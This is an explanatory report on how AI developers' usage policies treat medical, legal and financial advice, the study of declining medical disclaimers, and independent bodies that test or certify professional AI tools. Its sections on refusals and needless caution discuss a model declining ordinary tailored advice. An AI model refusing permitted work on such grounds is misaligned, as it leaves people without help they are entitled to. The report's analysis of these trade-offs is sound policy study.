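A ban on publishing test results may mislead buyers more if the vendor can waive it than if it is complete, because the vendor can choose to permit only good results. Suppose ten law firms test a tool on their own files and find error rates of 5%, 8%, 11% and so on up to 32%, with an average of 18.5%. If the vendor lets only the three firms with the lowest rates publish, other buyers will see an average of 8%.

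## Usage policies and warnings on medical, legal and financial advice

A usage policy sets rules for a developer's customers. The model's answers depend instead on its training, the developer's instructions to it and any automated filters. A developer can therefore change its policy without changing the model's answers, or the reverse, and OpenAI has done both.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

Until October 2022, businesses that built products on OpenAI's models had to wait for the company to approve each application, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). In November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register and said it would look for violations with automated and manual checks.

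Since then OpenAI has relied on written rules about professional advice, and it has rewritten them several times:

| Version | What OpenAI restricted | What made it acceptable | Whom the rule bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tailored legal or financial advice | Review by a qualified person | All users |
| February 2023 | Telling people whether they have a health condition, or how to treat one | No exception | All users |
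| January 2024 | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure of AI use and its limits | Probably only businesses building on OpenAI's models |
| October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice | "Appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | All users |
| November 2026 | Building or offering AI tools that give others such advice | The same | People who build or offer such tools |

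OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) were strictest about health. Customers could offer legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but the ban on diagnosis and treatment instructions had no such exception. Medical, legal and financial products for consumers also had to carry a disclaimer about AI's potential limitations.

It is less clear whom the 2024 rule applied to. The maker of an "expert longevity doctor" chatbot quoted it in *API usage policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, as a rule for people building on the company's models. Roth describes it in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* as part of the ChatGPT policy. OpenAI had three sets of rules at the time. The set that applied to everybody, according to a copy on WiredWhite's website, let people use the services "as you see fit" if they obeyed the law and harmed nobody.

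The later versions are stricter in one way, because the professional must now be licensed, not just qualified. But "appropriate involvement" is vaguer than "review". A doctor who helped design an app but never reads its answers might count as involved. OpenAI also dropped the requirement to tell people about the limitations of AI, which appears in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 text. A business can therefore comply with the policy without warning its customers, though the law may still require a warning.

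### False reports of a ban in October 2025

When the 2025 version took effect on October 29, many people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. The betting platform Kalshi announced this in a post it later deleted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* said that the chatbot would now only explain principles and refer people to a professional. Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT’s usage policy to preclude legal advice* also had an alarming headline, but its text predicted a far less dramatic effect.

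Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the reports were untrue and that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. Others soon confirmed that ChatGPT still answered. In *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, Yona asked it for a contract between a writer and an agent, and it drafted one and recommended consulting a legal professional about local requirements.

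OpenAI had already published the restriction on "tailored advice that requires a license" almost four weeks before the reports of a ban. The phrase appears in a copy of its *Usage policies* (2025) printed on October 3.

The October 3 copy is the new policy, posted early and marked as effective on October 29, so it doesn't show that the line about a licence is older than that policy. The Decoder reported that earlier versions already had the line, but this may reflect the early posting. Roth compared the new rule with the previous one and found them similar, except that the older rule did not mention a licence.

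Singhal also described the rule as "not a new change to our terms", which is slightly overstated. If the 2024 rule bound only businesses, OpenAI had just extended it to every user. But the headlines made a much bigger mistake by treating a rule about what customers may do as an instruction to the model about what to answer.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more detailed. The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, lists 11 areas in which a model's recommendation counts as high-risk, including law, medicine, finance, credit, housing and employment. In each area, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The person who receives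 the advice must also be told that AI helped produce it.

Anthropic's definitions are specific enough to settle many cases. It treats advising someone on what to deduct from their own taxes as high-risk, but not explaining how a deduction works. It also excludes general education, research for internal use, and help understanding advice a qualified person has already given.

Anthropic has changed who must follow these requirements and whom they protect. An earlier policy applied them to businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice, and made each business responsible for the accuracy of what it passed on. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the requirements did not cover dealings between businesses. The current version applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, but the legal, medical and financial definitions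 still concern advice to individuals. This part of the policy therefore does not protect a company that takes bad tax advice on its own accounts.

The rule in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that mentions health, finance and law forbids misleading claims of expertise made "in order to deceive". It would prohibit an app that pretends to be a cardiologist, but not one that gives a dangerously wrong dose while openly describing itself as AI, because nobody intended to deceive the patient.

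Google has had a rule against misleading claims of expertise since at least March 2023, when 9to5Google (2023) reproduced its policy. That version also restricted automated decisions in areas such as healthcare, employment and finance. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its models for building medical software, repeats the rule about expertise under a heading about content "intended to misinform". Even for these medical models, the rule concerns honesty about expertise rather than the accuracy of the advice.

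### Asking whether to stop a medicine

Suppose a woman with heart disease takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. It makes her tired and dizzy, so she asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking it. Stopping suddenly can cause chest pain or a heart attack.

What the policies require depends partly on whose chatbot she uses:

| Policy | She asks the developer's own chatbot | She asks a pharmacy's app built on the model |
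|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Unclear | A licensed professional must be involved |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | The rule on advice doesn't apply to her | A licensed professional must be involved |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Unclear | A qualified person must review the answer first, and she must learn that AI was used |
| Google's rule on claims of expertise | No breach unless someone intends to deceive | No breach unless someone intends to deceive |

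OpenAI's 2025 rule forbade the "provision" of advice, and a patient asking about herself doesn't obviously provide advice to anyone. The 2026 version removes most of the doubt about whether the rule applies to her, because it covers only tools that advise "others".

Anthropic's usage policy lists "stopping" a medication as a high-risk recommendation and does not explicitly exempt people who ask about their own medication. Taken literally, it would require them to have a pharmacist check Claude's answer before they relied on it. Anthropic probably meant to regulate people who pass advice on to others. But on that reading, nobody has to review what Claude tells a user directly, because the policy governs Anthropic's customers and not Anthropic.

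OpenAI's policy has the same gap. A pharmacy that builds an app on an OpenAI model must involve a licensed professional, but OpenAI can answer the same patient's question in ChatGPT without one. This difference may also give OpenAI a cost advantage over its own customers. If the pharmacy's app received 10,000 questions like hers each week and a pharmacist spent two minutes reviewing each answer, the reviews would take 333 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight pharmacists. The pharmacy could avoid that cost by keeping its answers general, but this would make them less useful.

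The policies don't determine what the model will write. The model could refuse to discuss the drug and tell the woman to call her doctor. It could give her a schedule for reducing the dose, based only on her message. Or it could explain why stopping suddenly is dangerous, ask whether she has fainted or had chest pain, and urge her to speak to the prescriber before changing anything. The last answer is clearly the best, but a developer has to train and test the model to get it.

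Marketing gives patients further reasons to rely on the answers. ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to people's own medical records, a practice that OpenAI restricts when its customers offer it. A patient who has connected her prescriptions and test results has little reason to treat an answer about her beta blocker as general health education.

### Terms of use as a liability shield

Lawyers saw the 2025 wording mainly as protection for OpenAI. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, said the company intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's advice to companies, also concluded that the revisions essentially aim to limit liability. The newsletter Mystery AI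 Hype Theater 3000 accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame for its chatbot's bad advice. OpenAI did not tell Bloomberg what it had intended.

OpenAI's terms of use could help protect it against claims from users. The company warns in them that its services may produce "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" output, so a user who relied on a wrong answer would find it harder to claim that OpenAI had promised a right one. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg that a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and OpenAI's wording makes it harder to argue that one existed. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms, but doubted that anyone could know yet whether the shift in liability would be enough.

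The 2026 wording makes a countersuit against an ordinary user less plausible, at least under the rule on professional advice, because a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction isn't building or offering a tool for others. The rule now protects OpenAI mainly against claims over other companies' products, where OpenAI can point out that the company offering the tool had agreed to involve a professional.

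Shifting responsibility for a model's mistakes to deployers could make patients and clients safer if deployers are better placed to catch those mistakes. A pharmacist, for example, can see a patient's full prescription history and call the patient's doctor. Anthropic makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what reaches the patient. But these policies don't require developers to disclose evidence of where their models tend to fail, and model cards seldom include it. The pharmacist therefore has to check every answer equally closely, and errors become easier to miss as the number of answers grows.

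### The decline of medical disclaimers

While OpenAI was revising its rules for customers, its models were giving fewer warnings. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) compared models released between 2022 and 2025. The tests used 500 common medical questions from internet searches and health websites, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with simple prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

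The researchers submitted every question and image to each model three times between February and April 2025. They then searched the answers for disclaimers, which they defined as statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. By this definition, the contract that ChatGPT drafted for Yona also had no disclaimer, although it recommended consulting a lawyer.

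Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from the only 2022 model tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The later figures combine models from companies that use disclaimers at different rates. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

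The type of question made a large difference:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All text models (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medicines | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Mental health questions alone account for about 16 percentage points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26.3% disclaimer rate. Wrong answers about medicines can quickly do harm, but disclaimers on those questions were almost absent from the start, and none of the four 2025 models gave any. The woman asking about her beta blocker would probably have received no disclaimer in 2022 either. A model might well have told her to see her doctor, but the study did not count such advice.

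Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin images and no other type. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four models and three image types is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure. If the individual results are correct, the rate fell by about half rather than the reported 95%, and Google's model gave nearly all the remaining disclaimers.

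The study has other limits. The researchers asked one question at a time. They used the developers' APIs, so they would have missed a permanent notice beneath a chat window. The answers are more than 18 months old, and developers have since replaced all the 2025 models in the study, so its figures can't show how often today's chatbots give a disclaimer.

### Why the disclaimers disappeared

Competition is one possible reason for the decline in disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested that companies might drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. He argued that people would then worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. This explanation fits the decline across several companies and what is known about their commercial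 interests. But Google was competing for the same users and kept many of its disclaimers on images, so competition didn't force every developer to remove them at the same pace.

Another explanation is that warnings became less necessary as models improved. Across all the images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was −0.70 for mammograms, but weaker and not statistically significant for chest X-rays and skin images. These correlations can't show that developers were responding to better results, because newer models tend to be more accurate and would also give fewer disclaimers if developers had removed the disclaimers for some other reason.

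Two details from the study count against accuracy as the main explanation. The disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% to zero across three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024, a very fast drop if the cause was gradual improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers on 80.7% of mental health questions but only 0.3% of questions about medicines. An early chatbot is unlikely to have been so much more reliable about drug interactions than about mental health. Its developer more likely considered mental health a sensitive subject.

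OpenAI's policy on professional advice did not change during those months of 2024, although the model's behaviour did. The policy's changelog has no entry between January 2024 and January 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI changed the policy but said the model's behaviour had not changed. Someone reading only the policies could not have noticed the 2024 change in behaviour and would have had good reason to assume there was one in October 2025.

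Users' complaints about needless caution may also have contributed to the decline in disclaimers. OpenAI says it updates its usage policies partly to make sure they are "not overly restrictive", but those policies are rules for customers, so the statement is weak evidence about why the models stopped giving disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers do not publish how their safety features work, which makes it difficult to link the decline to any particular decision. A developer could settle much of the question by publishing the reasons it recorded when it changed the training.

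### Do warnings change what people do?

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Their study measured how often disclaimers appeared, not whether readers acted on them. Pataranutaporn's research found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions. This suggests that an effective warning could help, but not that a standard sentence about being an AI would work.

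A disclaimer can also do harm by putting people off good advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their medicines, and 950 get a correct answer and 50 a dangerous one. If a disclaimer reduces the share who follow the advice from 80% to 60% in both groups, 190 fewer people follow correct advice and 10 fewer follow dangerous advice.

| | Follow correct advice | Follow dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
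| No disclaimer | 760 | 40 |
| Disclaimer on every answer | 570 | 30 |

In this invented example, the disclaimer stops ten people from following dangerous advice and 190 from following correct advice. It does more good than harm only if following a dangerous answer is, on average, more than 19 times as bad as ignoring a correct one. That might be true of advice about a beta blocker. Some of the 190 would also ask a pharmacist and get the same advice a day later, so the disclaimer would do them little harm.

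A selective warning would do better. Suppose the developer knows its model is weak on one type of question, which accounts for 100 of the 1,000 answers and 30 of the dangerous ones. A disclaimer on those 100 answers alone, with the same effect on readers, would stop six people from following dangerous advice and 14 from following correct advice. Readers would ignore about two correct answers for every dangerous one, compared with 19 before.

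The models in Sharma and colleagues' study already varied their disclaimers to some extent, adding significantly more to images that showed likely cancer or pneumonia than to normal or benign ones. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 52% of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. But these warnings followed the seriousness of the illness, which is not the same as the model's chance of being wrong. A model could be very good at recognising obvious tumours but poor at finding faint ones, and then patients whose mammograms seemed normal would need the warning more.

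A developer could test its warnings at little cost by randomly showing users the same answer with no warning, a standard disclaimer, or a warning about a specific weakness, and asking them afterwards what they did. The important measure would be whether the warning made people more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. A warning that lowers trust in both equally may reduce the developer's legal risk, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

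### Competence, harm and the law

OpenAI's rule applies to every model, so it is no stricter in fields where a model does badly and doesn't loosen as the model's scores improve. It depends instead on whether the advice "requires a license", which legislators decide. Most US states let people prepare tax returns for a fee without a state licence, so a business there could perhaps offer tailored tax advice from an OpenAI model with no professional involved, even if the model had tested poorly on tax. Anthropic's policy would require a qualified reviewer for the same advice if an individual was relying on it.

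OpenAI loosened its medical rule as its models improved, replacing its outright ban of 2023 with a requirement for professional review in 2024. The change might reflect growing confidence in the models, but OpenAI made it about 16 months before releasing HealthBench, its first public medical benchmark. It may have had good internal results when it changed the rule, though in its changelog it explained the revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

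The law better explains the wording. References to licences match the laws on unlicensed practice, and since November 2026 OpenAI has forbidden customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials. A California law in force since January 2026 has a very similar prohibition, according to Baker Donelson. OpenAI may have taken the idea from the law, or both may reflect the same worry about fake doctors.

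The timing of lawsuits is weaker evidence. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* notes that the 2025 policy came days before seven lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths and other harms. The company had published the text by October 3, so it can't have written the clause in response to the filings, though it may have expected legal trouble.

Anthropic's policy seems to depend mostly on how badly a mistake could hurt someone. It requires human review before a business uses Claude's recommendation to deny an insurance claim but, where the law allows, not before it pays one. Wrongly approving a claim is as much an error as wrongly denying one, but the insurer bears the loss instead of the patient. This is a sensible way to protect individuals, but it means that the list of high-risk areas doesn't show where Claude performs worst.

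A buyer therefore can't treat these rules as evidence that a model is weak in a field. A developer may restrict medical advice even if its model scores very well on medical tests. The rules also leave out many fields where models could be weak, such as engineering calculations or translation, because these rarely involve advising an individual on health, law or money.

### People who cannot pay a professional

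The strongest objection to tighter rules is that many people who ask a chatbot for advice have no affordable alternative. Someone facing eviction may be unable to pay a lawyer, and a patient without insurance may put off seeing a doctor for months. If models refused to give tailored advice, these people would go back to searching the web, while wealthy users could call a professional. Singhal made a milder version of this argument when he defended ChatGPT as a "great resource" for understanding legal and health information.

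Roberts predicted that OpenAI's policy would mostly hurt people who represent themselves in court. They would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice and get the same answers as before, but with less chance of holding the company responsible for a bad one. The 2026 wording should reduce this problem, since it no longer covers people who ask only for themselves.

Rules for deployers can hurt the same people less directly. A legal aid charity might build a tool that tells tenants how to respond to an eviction notice. If a lawyer must review every answer, the charity can help only as many tenants as its lawyers have time for. It could offer general information to everyone else, but a tenant due in court within days needs to know which form to file and by when.

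Critics reply that people without a professional are also the least able to notice a mistake. AI Spectrum India summarises their argument that unreviewed legal work puts people at risk if they don't recognise its limitations. It also gives the counterargument that access does more good as long as users understand they are getting guidance, not professional advice. That condition is hard to meet. In the British experiment with members of the public, access to a capable model did not reliably lead to better decisions.

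The argument for access is still a good reason not to make models refuse, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out information about where they fail. A tenant who knows that a chatbot often gets local filing deadlines wrong can use it to draft her letter and call the court clerk for free to check the date.

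## Independent bodies that test or certify AI for a profession

Nobody can warn a tenant that a chatbot gets local filing deadlines wrong until someone has discovered the problem. The developer may not have looked for it, and few tenants, clinics or small law firms can run a proper test themselves. An assurance body could do it for them. These bodies test, certify or accredit AI products, or the organisations that use them, so that other people can rely on the result. The United States nearly got a national network of testing laboratories for healthcare AI. Several smaller schemes exist now, but most don't check how often a model's answers are right.

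### What a tester needs

To check a developer's claim, a tester needs access to the product without the developer's consent, test data that the developer hasn't seen, income that doesn't depend on the verdict, and the freedom to publish failures.

A developer that can refuse a test is most likely to do so when it expects a poor score. Makers of specialised products can refuse more easily than makers of general chatbots, because anyone can buy access to a general chatbot and send it questions. Thomson Reuters, for example, turned down the Stanford researchers' requests to test its Westlaw tool.

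Private test data matter because a model that saw the questions in training may repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, cite research in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers from the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time, well above chance. But if the questions are never released, outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. Wohnig and colleagues warn that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls access, questions and scoring. They propose replacing a fixed share of the questions in each round and publishing the ones removed. A body with 200 tax questions could, for example, publish 40 a year and write 40 new ones. Accountants could judge whether the published questions were fair, and the other 160 would still allow a comparison with last year's models.

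A tester's access to a model can conflict with keeping the test questions secret. A tester who uses a model through its developer's servers doesn't need permission, but the developer receives every question. Wohnig and colleagues propose running each model in a sealed environment with a tamper-proof log instead. That would protect the questions, but the developer of a closed model would have to agree to put the model in that environment. A tester working without permission should assume that a question is no longer secret once a model has answered it.

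If developers pay for each test and can choose between testers, a tester known for harsh marking may lose repeat business. And an honest report of a poor result doesn't help buyers if the developer can keep it from them.

### The plan for 30 laboratories

In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates, proposed a national network of laboratories to test healthcare AI. CHAI's head, Brian Anderson, later promoted a network of roughly 30 laboratories that would reflect the country's geography and population. The plan collapsed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

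CHAI set high standards at first. In *Building Trust in Health AI*, it promised that results would be public and that testing laboratories would be certified under the ISO 17025 standard to keep out commercial conflicts of interest. The laboratories would measure accuracy, compare results between groups of patients, simulate a product's use in a hospital and keep monitoring it afterwards. Rural and community clinics without the expertise to test AI themselves stood to gain the most.

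In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who would pay for the tests, who the laboratories' main customers were, how poorer hospitals would get the results, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year, but CHAI didn't certify its first testing partnership until May 2025.

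Every possible payer for independent testing brings a problem. Developers who paid would have a reason to favour lenient laboratories. A hospital that paid would bear the whole cost of a result that every other hospital could use, so each hospital would have a reason to wait for another to go first. Government funding would avoid both problems, but it depends on who holds office.

CHAI's own finances raised similar questions. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, pledged $1.25 million. One start-up said that it and some others had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public. An organisation that certifies testers and earns money from AI companies needs to explain how it prevents that income from influencing its certification decisions.

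Critics also objected to the influence of large companies in CHAI, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon had joined. Republican members of Congress complained in June 2024 that small businesses were not guaranteed a role in its governance. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was among those who argued that CHAI would give big technology companies more control over which products reached the market. Two officials from the US health department sat on CHAI's board without votes until they resigned in July 2024, and their presence made the laboratories look to some like a future regulator.

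The worry that large companies would capture the network was reasonable. A company that helps design a test can steer it towards what its own product does well, and a fee that is trivial for Microsoft could be a serious expense for a start-up. But the planned network never opened, so there is no evidence of whether large companies would have skewed its results. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it had its own interest in the argument.

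Under Joe Biden, the health department promoted assurance laboratories, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do the work. The department opposed them after Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2025, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and wrote that they would not force taxpayers to fund the laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel", and Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI.

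That attack came too late to explain the laboratory plan's collapse. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan had ended near the start of Trump's second term, and CHAI announced its change of direction in June 2025. In his account, CHAI had expected hospitals to want tests before purchase, but they wanted help monitoring products they had already installed. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

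This explanation has some merit. A product's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's original sepsis model, so a national laboratory's score can't replace local monitoring. But a rich hospital's needs are a poor guide to those of a rural clinic that can't test anything. Such clinics may have wanted the laboratories but had no money to pay for them. Anderson also had a reason to prefer an explanation based on customers' wishes to one based on politics or poor planning.

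### The laboratory that did open

The closest match to the planned laboratories is a partnership that CHAI certified in May 2025. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, runs developers' models on hospitals' patient records in a secure environment. It began with heart failure models and records from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes terms that fell well short of CHAI's original promises. The developer pays for the test and decides whether to publish the result. Mount Sinai supplies test data and has also invested in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI's rules require testers to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't remove them. The service also can't show how a model would perform on a particular hospital's patients.

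BeeKeeperAI had no models to test when it opened. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many start-ups' models weren't ready, while others were already going on sale and another validation "could create waves for them". Buyers most need tests of products that are already on the market, but the makers of those products have the most to lose from them.

The other companies that CHAI brought in that summer mainly help hospitals keep track of their AI tools. In February 2026, CHAI told them to stop describing themselves as certified while it rebranded the programme.

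### Certifying the hospital instead of the model

CHAI also partnered with the Joint Commission, which evaluates more than 23,000 US healthcare organisations and programmes. The Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two would develop guidance and a certification. The voluntary certification, launched in 2026, covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and staff training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the certification does not validate individual products. CHAI wrote playbooks to help hospitals prepare, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.

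Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first in the country to earn the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). Its patients can infer that the network has procedures for choosing and monitoring its AI tools, but not that any particular tool gives good advice about, say, children's medicines.

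Good procedures can still reveal that a model is weak in a field, especially if hospitals share what they find. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one answer per thousand. A hospital that checks 300 answers has a 74% chance of seeing no such error (0.999³⁰⁰), and may conclude that the model is safe. If a hundred hospitals each checked 300 answers and pooled the results, they could expect to find about 30 such errors. The Joint Commission is well placed to organise this pooling because it already deals with so many hospitals.

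Two other American schemes date from September 2025. One is run by URAC, which has accredited healthcare organisations for 35 years and now accredits the AI programmes of both developers and users. Its president, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". About ten organisations had signed contracts by the end of that year. Griffin said that few organisations will seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators are reluctant to require something few organisations have.

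The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, published a standard for AI that makes health predictions. It covers areas such as data checks, explainability and testing, but excludes generative AI, so a developer can't use it to vouch for a medical chatbot. Companies declare their own compliance, and the association neither reviews these declarations nor knows how many companies use the standard. Industry bodies' standards aren't always lax, however. The association tightened an earlier standard for step counters after companies complained that it was too easy to meet.

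The American Heart Association is working with a company called Dandelion Health on something closer to CHAI's original idea, a laboratory to validate AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The laboratory may be easier to finish than a national network for all of medicine because it needs fewer kinds of data and experts. But it would not cover the general models that patients and doctors use for other medical questions.

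### Britain's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses public money to run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where the agency and AI companies can try out products and rules together. The second phase began in April 2025 and covered seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

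MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* gives the scheme's aim as understanding how current regulation works in practice and where it could change, so taking part does not certify that a product is accurate. Developers take part by agreement, and the scheme covers medical devices. A general chatbot may not count as a medical device if its developer says it isn't meant for diagnosis.

The AI Airlock programme's funding is the part most worth copying. Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026) reports that the health department will provide £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. The agency therefore has no need to please the companies it works with. If a later phase took seven products a year, the budget would allow about £170,000 for each, including staff. That could pay for a serious expert test, if the agency chose to run one.

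### Vals AI and the vendors that withdrew

Vals AI, an American start-up founded in 2024, has done much of the independent testing in law and finance. It builds benchmarks for the work of lawyers, bankers and doctors. For its first study of legal products, published in February 2025, eight large law firms helped create more than 500 sample questions with reference answers. Vals compared the products with lawyers who did not know they were taking part in a study.

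Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* gives evidence that legal AI products are better at some tasks than others. Harvey's assistant scored 94.8% at answering questions about documents, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers. At redlining (marking changes to a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7%, and the two products that took part scored 65.0% and 53.6%. A law firm could use these figures to decide which work to give to AI.

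However, Vals tested products only with their vendors' approval, let each vendor choose its tasks, and allowed vendors to withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals had written the report. vLex withdrew from building chronologies, and Harvey from research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. That left only one product in the EDGAR test, which was the hardest. The product, made by a small company called Vecflow, scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%. Vecflow therefore looked the weakest, but readers couldn't tell whether Harvey's product had done even worse.

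Vals named the vendors that withdrew, so buyers, unlike the investors in Dye's model, knew that a result existed. That gave the vendors less to gain from silence. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that people would "rightly or wrongly" treat LexisNexis' withdrawal as damning. LexisNexis said it withdrew because an upgrade had made the results out of date, but buyers had no score to check that explanation against.

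Some vendors had complained that they hadn't known about the first study, so in May 2025 Vals publicly invited vendors to join its next one, on legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the October results covered three specialist products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. The results did not include the market leaders.

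*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the benchmark and gave no reason when asked. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for AI tools sold to large organisations. That may be a fair criticism, but vLex could have made it in a published reply to its score. The finding that AI now beats lawyers at legal research therefore does not cover the three largest research platforms, which many lawyers use.

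Vals has more freedom with general models. In November 2026 it released two studies with NextLadder Ventures, an investment organisation. One tested 23 models on civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local help, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). A tenant who knew this could get the name of a legal aid office from another source. The other study concluded that leading models still miss critical details when they give financial advice, according to NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026).

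### Who pays Vals

Vals charges companies for evaluations, and it disclosed that at least one vendor in its first legal study was a customer. Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar* reports that Rayan Krishnan, a co-founder, compares this to students paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students also pay whether or not they do well, but the SAT's owner loses almost nothing if one disappointed student goes elsewhere, while a tester with ten equally large customers would lose a tenth of its revenue if one left.

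Vals also has reasons to be strict. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) writes that large businesses use its results to choose models, and they would have no reason to pay for scores that proved unreliable. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have cited its results in model cards. This gives Vals good publicity, but each developer decides which scores to cite and can still leave out bad ones.

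Vals raised $40 million in August 2026. Andreessen Horowitz, which had criticised CHAI, led the round, and NextLadder Ventures also invested. Andreessen Horowitz evidently does not object to independent testing in principle. Its investment creates another possible conflict of interest, because a venture capital firm may also own shares in companies whose products Vals tests. NextLadder benefits if Vals succeeds but has no obvious interest in any particular model's score.

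Vals AI's *About Vals* explains that the company keeps its test sets private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust its choice of questions, as Wohnig and colleagues warn. Releasing old questions regularly would make that trust easier to earn.

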